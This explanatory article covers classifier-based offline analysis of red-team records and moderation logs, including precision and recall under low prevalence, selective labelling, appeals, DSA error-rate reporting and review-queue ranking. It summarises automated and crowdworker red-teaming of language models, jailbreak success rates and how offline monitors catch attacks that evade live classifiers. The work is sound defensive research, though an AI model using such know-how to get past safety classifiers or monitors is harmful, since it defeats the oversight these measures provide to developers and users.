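# Using classifiers to analyse red-team results and moderation logs after the fact

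## Records, classifiers and error rates

In AI safety and content moderation, offline analysis means examining stored records after the event, usually with classifiers. A classifier is a model that labels or scores a record for a defined kind of violation, such as a threat of violence or instructions for a weapon. In red teaming, people or programs attack an AI system to find out what harmful behaviour they can get it to produce. Each attempt produces a red-team record, which contains the attack, the system's response, the settings used and the verdict on whether the attack succeeded. Ordinary use produces a moderation log, which shows what a company flagged, which rule or classifier flagged it, what action followed and whether a person reviewed it. Developers also keep transcripts of evaluation runs, in which they test what a model can do and how it behaves.

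Red-team results and moderation logs are too numerous for anyone to read in full. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a search through roughly 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training runs.

Live blocking uses similar classifiers, but they score a conversation while it is under way and can stop a reply before it reaches the user, so delay and the amount of computation matter at every step. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the first generation of its live "Constitutional Classifiers" had cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. The final system in the follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds less than a fortieth of the computation that one of the paper's earlier designs required.

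According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), offline monitors perform better than live ones because they face looser limits on computing and delay, but they cannot intervene right away. The company uses them to estimate how often attackers get past the live classifiers, to find new jailbreaks, and to measure how often the live classifiers stop legitimate work. Privacy and retention rules also limit offline analysis, since nobody can analyse deleted conversations.

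People use stored records to decide what to review first, find what everyone missed at the time, estimate the prevalence of violations, and learn what attackers are changing. Triage means deciding which records people review, and in what order, when there are too many to read. Prevalence is the true share of all records that violate a stated policy, or the share of all views on a platform where one post may have a million readers. Some of the answers can be found only by looking across records. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries, because an automated influence operation may look harmless one message at a time.

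### From a record to a flag

Part of the work doesn't need a model. A program can compare a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with a database of known child sexual abuse material, as Anthropic does, or search a transcript for text in the format of an internet address. In the search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first scanned for public IP addresses and web addresses as signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that matched. Rules like these are predictable and take little compute, but they find only what their writers thought to look for.

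Small trained models learn from labelled examples. Meta built Llama Guard by further training a 7-billion-parameter language model to sort conversations into safe and unsafe. WildGuard, a similar model, detects malicious requests, harmful responses and model refusals. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists both alongside the HarmBench classifiers, which belong to a framework for evaluating red-team attacks. There they act as judges, a term for any classifier or person that decides whether a red-team attack succeeded.

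Traditional classifiers, such as those in OpenAI's Moderation API (a service that checks content for developers), are not given the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they infer it from examples, so they must be retrained when the policy changes. A prompted language model instead takes the written policy and the record together and returns a decision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and also produces its reasoning, which a reviewer can inspect. This is useful for offline analysis because a company that changes a rule can run last year's log again under the new wording. However, the prompted model takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it.

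Companies therefore use the two in sequence. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to pick out content in the area of concern, and a slower reasoning model then examines what they flag. The classifiers have to flag content broadly, because the reasoning model never receives anything they miss.

Most classifiers produce a score before they produce a verdict. Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier, is one example. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents it as an open-weight model for text and images. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, the operator writes a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", the model answers yes or no, and the system converts the probabilities of the two answers into a number between 0 and 1. The operator then sets a threshold, the score above which a record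 counts as flagged. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of a violation. To interpret the scores, someone has to compare them with a gold set, a collection of records that policy experts have carefully labelled for testing a classifier.

### Error rates when violations are rare

Take an invented log of 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 of which violate the policy. Prevalence is 0.1%. A classifier flags 90% of the violations and 1% of the harmless conversations, which gives these counts:

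| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of true violations that the classifier flags, in this case 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Some papers call it sensitivity or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless records that the classifier flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are true violations, here 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%. A reviewer who opens the flagged records in random order will find about eleven harmless ones for every true violation.

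Those figures surprise people because 90% and 1% sound like the error rates of a good classifier. The trouble lies in the sizes of the two groups. Harmless conversations outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so 1% of the large group comes to far more than 90% of the small one. In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Substituting the numbers gives a precision of 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%. An engineer can improve precision more by reducing false positives than by raising recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, with recall unchanged, would raise it to 47%.

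Real violations can be rarer still. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. If the invented classifier kept the same error rates, its precision would be 3.5% for self-harm and 1.5% for hateful content with threats. On a test set split evenly between violations and harmless records, its precision would be 98.9%.

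Plain accuracy, the share of all records that a classifier gets right, hides the problem. The invented classifier is 99.0% accurate, but a program that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. Markov and colleagues met the same effect when auditing their human labellers, whose agreement with the auditors could look excellent because nearly everything was harmless. So for each category they audited ten samples that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%.

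Published comparisons of classifiers mostly use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a set of text benchmarks, according to The Decoder, Mistral's paper gives Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 84.9% each, Qwen3Guard-8B 84.0% and Llama Guard 4 69.1%. Such figures help in choosing between classifiers, but they are a poor guide to precision on a particular log, because F1, like precision, changes with prevalence. The invented classifier would have an F1 score of 94% on the half-and-half test set and 15% on the million conversations.

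Analysts need error rates from real traffic, but companies seldom publish them. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card reports separate evaluations offline and in live use, and includes a section on how to understand precision in live use. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call the release a rare move in a field where platforms had relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers.

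In the table, the classifier flagged 1.09% of the log, about eleven times the true prevalence of violations, so analysts need to correct a raw count of flags for the classifier's error rates before reporting it as a violation rate.

### Origins

Three pieces of work from 2022 and 2023 set out much of the method. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues automated both the attacks and the classification of the replies. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher that the team had trained on an existing set of hostile dialogues. For other harms, a simple rule could replace the classifier, such as a function that checks a reply for a social security number. The classifier marked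 the replies to 18,444 of half a million questions (3.7%) as offensive. The team then trained the question-writing model with the classifier's score as its reward. In one version, the share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but the model mostly repeated one successful line of questioning, with the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions.

All of those numbers are counts of flags. If the classifier had wrongly flagged 1% of the inoffensive replies (an invented rate), nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 flags would be false. Perez and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and advise using a classifier that produces many false positives only to find candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They add that lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false flags.

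In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers attack language models of three sizes, with and without various safety measures, and published the 38,961 attacks for others to analyse. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Each worker rated the success of the attack from 0 to 4, and a separate model gave every reply a "harmlessness" score. The team also plotted all the transcripts by similarity of content and found kinds of attack nobody had asked for, including a small cluster of subtle attempts to draw out misinformation.

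An attack success rate is the share of attack goals in a red-team exercise that a judge counts as met, so it depends on the judge. Ganguli and colleagues measured how much judges differ by having three reviewers reread 1,000 of the transcripts. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to yes or no. Because judges disagree this much, their verdicts don't give a classifier a reliable ground truth to learn from.

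The two measures of success also gave different results. Larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones, according to the attackers' own ratings. But models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (a method that rewards a model for responses people prefer) became harder to attack on the harmlessness score as they grew. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that training had pushed those models to maximise that same score, so the second result is difficult to take at face value.

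Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used a lightweight moderation classifier, with a separate output for each of eight categories, to score a large random batch of stored prompts from real users. They then picked a small part of the batch for people to label, drawing some samples at random, some from the records with high scores, and some from those with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process. In an experiment with this procedure, they scored 500,000 samples per round and sent about 2,000 to the labellers. Around 40% of the samples chosen this way contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of samples chosen purely at random.

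For self-harm, adding 60,000 labelled samples from production to the public and synthetic training data raised a summary measure of precision across all levels of recall (1 is perfect) from 0.086 to 0.621. The random draw matters more than its modest yield suggests, because it is the only way a violation that the model scores close to zero can reach a labeller. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* still uses the public test set from this work, and reports an F1 score of 82.9% for both sizes of that model.

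By 2026 this work is usually done with language models trained or prompted for safety classification, often after a first pass by a filter that needs less compute. *Defensive M2S* (2026) calls such models the dominant approach. Many of them are used both live and offline. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, for instance, lists both live filtering of inputs and outputs and offline labelling as uses. The classifier that counts violations is therefore often the one a company deployed to stop them, so any violations it misses, like the 100 unflagged ones in the invented log, are also missing from its count.

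## What red-team records and moderation logs contain and leave out

Offline analysis can use only what somebody saved at the time. For red teaming, that means more than the prompt and the reply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound, often because studies differ in details they leave vague. Those details include the system's configuration, the judge, the criteria for success and the rule for combining several attempts into one result. A moderation log needs less about the attack and more about the decision. Between them, the two kinds of record need these fields:

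| Field | What to store | What an analyst can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack goal | The harmful result the tester wanted | Decide whether the attack succeeded |
| Full exchange | Every prompt, response and tool call | Judge the case again, or see a violation spread over several messages |
| Model and settings | Model version, system prompt, temperature | Repeat the attack, or separate a change in the model from a change in the attackers |
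| Number of attempts | Every try, including the failures | Calculate a success rate |
| Classifier version | The exact model or prompt that scored the record | Separate a rise in violations from a change of classifier |
| Score | The number behind the flag | Test another threshold or rank the records |
| Threshold | The cut-off in force that day | Compare the number of flags in two periods |
| Policy version | The wording in force that day | Say which rule the record broke |
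| Action | Removal, warning, suspension or nothing | Find out what followed from a flag |
| Reviewer's verdict | Each reviewer's label, and whether they had seen the score | Calculate precision or measure disagreement |
| Appeal | The outcome, the reason and the original decision | Use reversals as evidence of mistakes |

The settings include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries, so a single recorded success means little without the number of attempts.

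Chouldechova and colleagues also separate the policy's real criteria for success from the judge, which only approximates them. If the record includes the whole response and not just the word "success", analysts can rescore it later with a better judge. Otherwise, the first judge's mistakes carry over into every later analysis.

A yes-or-no column doesn't record enough about appeals. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, warn about tables of restored posts that mix successful appeals with bulk corrections, such as restoring everything a faulty classifier removed. They also require analysts to match each reversal to the decision it reversed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in March and reverses 40 removals that month, but 25 of those 40 removals were made in February. Only the other 15 reversals count against March's removals, plus any later reversals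 of removals made in March.

It is also easy to forget to log why a record was reviewed. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-triage system whose operators log each item's probability of being selected for audit. Without that probability, an analyst can't tell how many unaudited items each audited one represents.

### What counts as one record

A hypothetical log contains 1,000 user messages in 100 conversations from 20 accounts. One user sends twelve violating messages over three conversations, and another sends one.

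| Unit | Violating | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 13 | 1,000 | 1.3% |
| Conversation | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Account | 2 | 20 | 10% |

The message, conversation and account rates are all correct. If the first user sends twelve more violating messages in one of the same conversations, the message rate nearly doubles and the other two don't change. A company deciding how many users to suspend needs the account rate. The conversation rate is more useful for planning reviewers' time, since a reviewer usually has to read the whole exchange.

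The violation rate depends even more on the unit of counting in agent runs, where a model works through a task over many steps. If a run of 400 steps contains one forbidden action, the violation rate is 0.25% when counted by step and 100% when counted by run. A classifier that scores each step separately may miss a violation made up of several harmless-looking steps, while a classifier that gets the whole run at once has to find one bad step among 400.

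User reports can outnumber the cases they describe, because many people may report the same post. Agarwal and colleagues count one case for each combination of item and type of harm, so fifty reports of one post count as one case if they all allege the same harm.

Sometimes the decision concerns an account but the evidence is a single post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes this problem. The centre is an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. When a user challenges an account suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. In some cases the platform sends the text of the user's profile instead, which is of little use. Even the right post may not be enough to explain a suspension that followed a long series of posts.

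### What never reaches the log

When a live classifier blocks a request, the model never writes a reply, so the log can't show whether the model would have refused anyway. An analyst can replay the request with the classifier switched off, but that tests the model without its usual protection, and the model may be newer than the one the attacker faced. If the company logs only the requests that got an answer, the blocked attempt is missing too, and a week of successfully blocked attacks looks the same as a week with few attacks.

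Selective deletion can make violations look more common than they were. Suppose that in the running example of 1,000,000 conversations, the company deletes all but the 10,890 flagged conversations after a month. A later analyst would find 900 violations in the remaining records, or 8.3%, when the true prevalence was 0.1%. The 100 missed violations were deleted with the other unflagged conversations. Privacy rules can also remove part of a record. Markov and colleagues masked possible personal information in OpenAI's production data before using it, which protects users but could hide a violation such as exposing someone's address.

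Some systems produce no log that the developer can read. If a company releases a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, and their conversations stay there. Other logs omit part of a company's activity. The EU keeps a public database in which platforms must file a statement of reasons for each moderation action that affects a user. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared this database with the platforms' own summary reports for the second half of 2025. X reported taking 20.87 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contained none of them.

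Red-team records also depend on what testers write down. If a tester tries 50 prompts, succeeds with five and records only the ten most interesting, including all five successes, the recorded success rate is 50% instead of 10%. Leaving out failed attempts also removes evidence that a defence works. Even an archive that keeps every transcript may not provide complete evidence. Anthropic's first scan of its evaluation transcripts missed some relevant ones, and investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face case had to deal with altered transcripts.

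Appeals Centre Europe's figures show unusually clearly how often the disputed content is missing. The centre made 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. It could review the content in 2,907 of them, and it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of those, or 59%. In the other 7,378, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting these defaults as ordinary reversals would give an overturn rate of 88%, but most of those reversals would be due to missing content.

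Leaving out cases with missing content can also skew the results. Account suspensions made up 44% of the eligible disputes, but the centre received the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 such cases. Among the cases it reviewed, it overturned about 35% of suspensions, 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up. Weighting these rates by each type's share of eligible disputes gives an overall overturn rate of about 49% instead of 59%. That calculation assumes that the missing cases resemble the reviewed ones, which nobody can check without the content.

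### Why a past decision is a poor label

The action column may show that the company removed a post, but that doesn't prove the post was a violation, because reviewers disagree. They disagreed, for example, about the red-team transcripts that Ganguli and colleagues had them reread. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions leave annotators to rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels make it harder for a model to learn from them.

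They looked for wrong labels by splitting the training data in two, training a model on each half and scoring the other half with it. Where a model disagreed with the existing label, they marked the record as suspect. They then audited a random portion of the suspect records, and if more than 30% of those had wrong labels, they sent all the suspect records back for labelling. This method finds isolated errors, but it is much less likely to find a mistake that labellers made consistently, because both models learn it from their half of the data.

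Moderation rules also change. In January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech on its platforms, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). A post that Meta removed in 2024 might have stayed up a year later. If an analyst pools the two years without a policy version on each record, the rule change will look like inconsistency among reviewers or an improvement in users' behaviour.

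Showing reviewers the classifier's score can also affect their verdicts. Someone who opens a record with "hate speech, 0.97" at the top may lean towards agreeing, especially near the end of a long queue. Their agreement then overstates the classifier's precision, because the score itself caused some of it. A company can measure this effect by hiding the score on a random share of cases and comparing the verdicts. For checking appeals, Agarwal and colleagues similarly recommend that the person who judges the case again shouldn't know how the appeal ended.

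Appeals appear to offer an outside check on moderation decisions, because the complaints come from outside the company. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

This doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong, since people appeal when they feel wronged, know how to appeal and think it worth the trouble. A spammer with a thousand accounts may not bother, and neither may a teenager whose harmless joke was removed. The cases that go on to an outside body have been selected further. In the first half of 2025, such bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed, from just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

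The rate also depends on which organisations bring complaints. Appeals Centre Europe received large batches from civil society groups about hate speech that platforms had left up. Where it could review the content, it sided with the Slovak group digiQ in 84% of cases and with the Polish association "NEVER AGAIN" in 64%. The gap might come from differences between the two countries' content or just as easily from how carefully each group chose its cases, and the decisions alone aren't enough to tell which.

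Agarwal and colleagues at Meta propose a more modest use for appeals. Their proposal is theoretical, and they don't test it on platform data. If a platform reverses a removal after reviewing the same evidence under the same rules, it has conceded a mistake. The number of these reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, regardless of who chose to appeal. This minimum still holds when few users appeal, though it is less informative.

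In one example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000, so at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. If the platform had promised in advance to keep wrongful removals below 3%, it has missed its target. Some of the reversals may be goodwill gestures or clerical errors, but the platform has still missed its target unless these make up more than 36.2% of reversals (1 − 30,000 ÷ 47,000).

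Reversals on appeal are evidence of moderation errors, but a small number of them doesn't show that a platform moderates well. A platform can reduce the number by rejecting more appeals. The second reviewer also works from the same policy and training as the first, so if both misread a rule in the same way, the wrongful removal stands and isn't counted as an error.

### When people review only what the classifier flagged

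All of these problems concern reviewed records, but in many logs most records have no verdict. In the running example, reviewers open the 10,890 flagged conversations, confirm 900 violations, and never open the other 989,110 conversations. An analyst who calculates recall from the log divides the 900 flagged violations by all known violations, which are the same 900, and gets 100%. True recall is 90%. The calculation would still give 100% if the classifier had missed 10,000 violations.

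Precision doesn't have the same problem, because reviewers saw every flagged record. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured precision on the social network by having people judge a sample of posts that the service had flagged. Measuring recall required a second sample, drawn at random from the whole stream of posts.

Medicine has the same problem, which Begg and Greenes described in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* (1983). A cheap test identifies patients who may have a disease, and an expensive or painful procedure, such as a biopsy, determines whether they do. Doctors order the procedure for most patients who test positive but for few who test negative.

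Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and that the test is positive for 80 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors biopsy all 170 positives and a random tenth of the 830 negatives. They would expect to find two cases of the disease among those 83 negatives. Recall calculated from the biopsied patients alone is 80 out of 82, or 98%, although the test finds only 80% of cases. The false positive rate calculated from the same patients is 90 out of 171, or 53%, although the true rate is 10%.

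The correction is to let each biopsied negative stand for ten. The two cases become twenty, and recall becomes 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%. In general, where the shares of violations come from reviewed records:

recall = (flagged records × share of violations among them) ÷ (flagged records × share of violations among them + unflagged records × share of violations among them)

This works only if, among patients with the same test result, the choice of whom to biopsy is unrelated to who is ill. If doctors biopsy the patients with negative results who have the worst symptoms, they might find twelve of the twenty cases. Multiplying by ten would then give 120 missed cases and a recall of 40%. Doctors can correct for symptoms they recorded, but not for unrecorded hunches. The correction doesn't help in the running example, because reviewers opened no unflagged conversations and so found no missed cases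 to multiply.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave the wider problem its usual name in *The selective labels problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases that defendant, so the data have no outcomes for anyone who stayed in jail. Judges may also notice things in the courtroom that aren't recorded in the file, so it is unsafe to assume that jailed and released defendants with similar files are alike.

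A method called contraction uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known. An algorithm ranks these defendants by risk and removes the riskiest until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers can then compare the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter judge's, provided the judges handled similar cases.

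In moderation, the nearest equivalent to a lenient judge is a period with a low threshold, when reviewers saw records that a higher threshold would have left out. Their verdicts help in testing a stricter classifier, but not on records that scored below the lowest threshold the company ever used, which is where the worst misses are. Labels for those records have to come from another source, such as random audits of unflagged records.

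User reports are another source. Agarwal and colleagues treat a confirmed report as a known miss, so the number of confirmed reports sets a ceiling on recall. If users of the running example's service reported 30 of the 100 missed violations and reviewers confirmed them, recall could be at most 900 ÷ 930, or 97%. This is still well above the true 90%, but it shows that the 100% figure is wrong. The method also needs a complete count of the violations the company caught, because the calculated ceiling will be too low if the analyst leaves out violations that another team removed.

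### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must publish these indicators at least twice a year and break them down by official EU language.

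The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords, and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, but it found only 33% of the toxic ones, and 42% of what it removed wasn't toxic. A platform could truthfully report the 95% figure and omit the other two. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for reading "accuracy" as precision and recall.

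The Commission has since moved in that direction. Its standard template asks for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", with an explanation of how the platform calculated them. The wording is awkward, since recall depends on violations that the system didn't remove. The first reports to follow the template cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures of the eight largest social media platforms, which make up the first three columns here:

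| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% at most |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
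| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

Read straight down, the recall column suggests that X catches nearly everything and YouTube almost nothing. The last column is a reason not to read it that way. It doesn't come from the platforms, but follows from their three figures if one set of records produced all of them:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

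Dividing the share of records that the system got wrong by the number of errors (misses plus false flags) per true violation gives the share of records that were violations. By this calculation, violations made up about 1% of the records behind Facebook's figures, which is plausible for a whole platform, and about three-quarters of those behind X's. X's records look more like a collection of posts that somebody had already picked out as suspicious, and recall measured on such a collection leaves out every violation that nobody suspected.

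If Snapchat had calculated its figures from a single set of records using the usual definitions, 94% precision and 95% recall would put accuracy at about 90% or higher, whatever the mix of content. The accuracy it reports is lower, so it must have used different records, different weights or a different definition for at least one of the three figures.

TikTok's figures fit a calculation that includes almost no harmless content that the system correctly left alone. Social Media Today, a trade publication, reported that in the same period TikTok's automated systems "actioned 93.8% of all violating content without human review", which is identical to TikTok's recall figure. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) put the automated share of removals at 94.1% for the first half of 2026. TikTok's "recall" may be the share of its removals that software made without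 a person, though the match doesn't prove it. If so, the figure leaves out violations that neither software nor people found, as in the log with 900 confirmed violations and no misses.

Even one company's figures are hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the template applied. Six months later, the company reported 91.8%. Its moderation may have become worse, but it is at least as likely that the definition of accuracy changed.

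The template lets platforms choose what evidence to give. Agarwal and colleagues describe three options the rules permit. A platform can have people re-review a sample of its removals, which costs money but gives an independent check. It can define accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, which costs almost nothing but produces a figure that improves whenever the platform rejects more appeals. Or it can describe its accuracy in words. They add that the rules don't require platforms to declare a target in advance, so no published error rate counts as a failure.

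A reported error rate depends on the denominator as much as on the evidence. Meta reported that it removed less than 1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. If one removal in ten were wrong (an invented rate), Meta could describe the same mistakes as 10% of removals or as less than 0.1% of all content.

A breakdown by language might have revealed weak spots, but the platforms' language figures are incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead of language, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and X covered seven of the EU's 24 official languages.

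The European Commission promised in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) that outsiders could now check the reports against the public database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two and found that they often differed even on the number of actions. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, Facebook's figures were fairly close, with 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. The database had 0.17 million for YouTube's user content, against 29.95 million in the report, and 0.69 million for Snapchat, against 19.79 million. With gaps this large, an outsider can't tell which decisions an error rate covers.

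Wei and colleagues suggest publishing the four counts behind every such rate: violations flagged, violations missed, harmless items flagged and harmless items left alone. Anyone could then calculate accuracy, precision or recall and see how many violations the test set contained. An ordinary moderation log can provide the two counts of flagged items once people have reviewed them, but the other two counts require people to review content that no classifier flagged.

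## Ranking a review queue

The classifier in the running example flags 10,890 conversations, of which 900 are violations. A team that can review 500 a day would need 22 days to read them all, so the order of review matters. The steps, in order, are to remove duplicates, group related records, score them, calibrate the scores, rank the records, assign them to reviewers and feed the verdicts back into the system.

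### Duplicates and groups

Duplicates waste reviewers' time. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes the simulator Facebook used to plan its human review, reports that two users who flagged the same post at different times created two review jobs. An analyst can merge exact copies by digital fingerprint and near-copies by the similarity of their text. The merged record should keep the number of copies, since a jailbreak prompt that turns up 400 times is a bigger problem than one that turns up once. A single verdict can cover every copy only if the context is the same, because a question about the lethal dose of a cleaning product means something different after a message about a toddler who has swallowed some.

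Grouping combines records that make sense only when read together, such as all the conversations from one account. For cyber misuse of GPT-5.5, OpenAI escalates whole accounts. An account that reaches a set risk level may get an automated review and, in some cases, a human one.

A group of conversations also needs a score. If ten conversations each have an independent 10% chance of being a violation, the chance that at least one is a violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Conversations from one account are rarely independent, though. A crime novelist can set off the same false flag ten times, and the formula would then give the account a high priority because of one repeated mistake.

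### Checking what a score means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the share of violations that people find. Of all the records it scores at 0.8, 80% should be violations. To check this, an analyst runs the classifier over a gold set, sorts the records into bands by score and compares each band's average score with its share of violations. Here are some invented results:

| Score band | Records | Average score | Violations | Share of violations |
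|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 400 | 0.60 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 90 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 60 | 60% |

This classifier is overconfident in every band. The average gap between a band's score and its observed share, weighted by the number of records (the "expected calibration error"), is 0.48. The simplest fix is to replace each score with its band's observed share, so that 0.80 becomes 0.30. These shares are estimates, though. The top band has only 100 records, so its true share could easily be 50% or 70%.

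The classifier still puts the bands in the right order, which would be enough if the queue held one kind of violation and one classifier scored all of it. Calibration matters when the queue mixes scores from several classifiers, or when the analyst multiplies the score by something else, such as severity. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, similarly distinguishes temperature scaling, which makes probability thresholds interpretable, from the ranking of items by the model's confidence, which decides which items go to people.

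Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of a score's odds by a constant that the analyst fits on labelled data. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The method keeps the scores in the same order and needs little data, but it can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. It couldn't correct the lowest band in the table, where the average score is 0.60 but only 10% of items are violations. Correcting that band would also require adding an offset.

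The make-up of the gold set matters just as much. Many gold sets contain far more violations than real traffic does, because experts' time is expensive and harmless records teach them little. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a gold set that is half violations. A score of 0.8 there means odds of 4 to 1. In the running example, harmless conversations outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so the same score means odds of 4 to 999, or a 0.4% chance. In general:

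odds in the log = odds in the gold set × (odds of a violation in the log ÷ odds of a violation in the gold set)

This correction assumes that both the violations and the harmless records in the gold set resemble those in the log. A random sample of the log avoids this assumption but may contain hardly any violations.

A language model's stated confidence may be unreliable. Asking the model the same question several times and counting its answers gives another estimate, but *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) notes that this is expensive at the scale of a working platform. The paper instead combines other signals to predict when the model is likely to be wrong and a person should take over.

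### Why probability alone ranks badly

Sorting by probability would work if every violation were equally serious and took equally long to review. Otherwise it fills the day with obvious but minor cases. A better rule ranks records by how much harm a reviewer can expect to find per minute:

priority = probability × severity ÷ review minutes

| Case | Probability | Severity | Review minutes | Priority |
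|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.05 | 50 | 5 | 0.50 |

Ranking by probability alone gives the order A, B, C, while the formula gives B, C, A. In ten minutes, a reviewer could read five cases like A and find 4.5 units of severity on average, or read two like B and find 8, or two like C and find 5.

Facebook's "review value" follows the same reasoning. Makhijani and colleagues define it as the rate of bad experiences prevented relative to review effort, and estimate it from predicted views, severity and review time.

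Calibration errors directly affect the ranking. If B's true probability were 0.1, its priority would be 0.4 and it would drop from first place to last.

Dividing by review time can also rank violations in long agent runs too low. If a violation like B were in a run that takes 40 minutes to read, its priority would be 0.1, and it would wait behind every trivial case like A. An attacker could also lower a conversation's priority by padding it. The company can cap the number of minutes in the formula, or use a language model to cut the reading time. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes assistants that highlight the relevant policy clauses so that the reviewer doesn't have to search the rules.

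### Who sets severity

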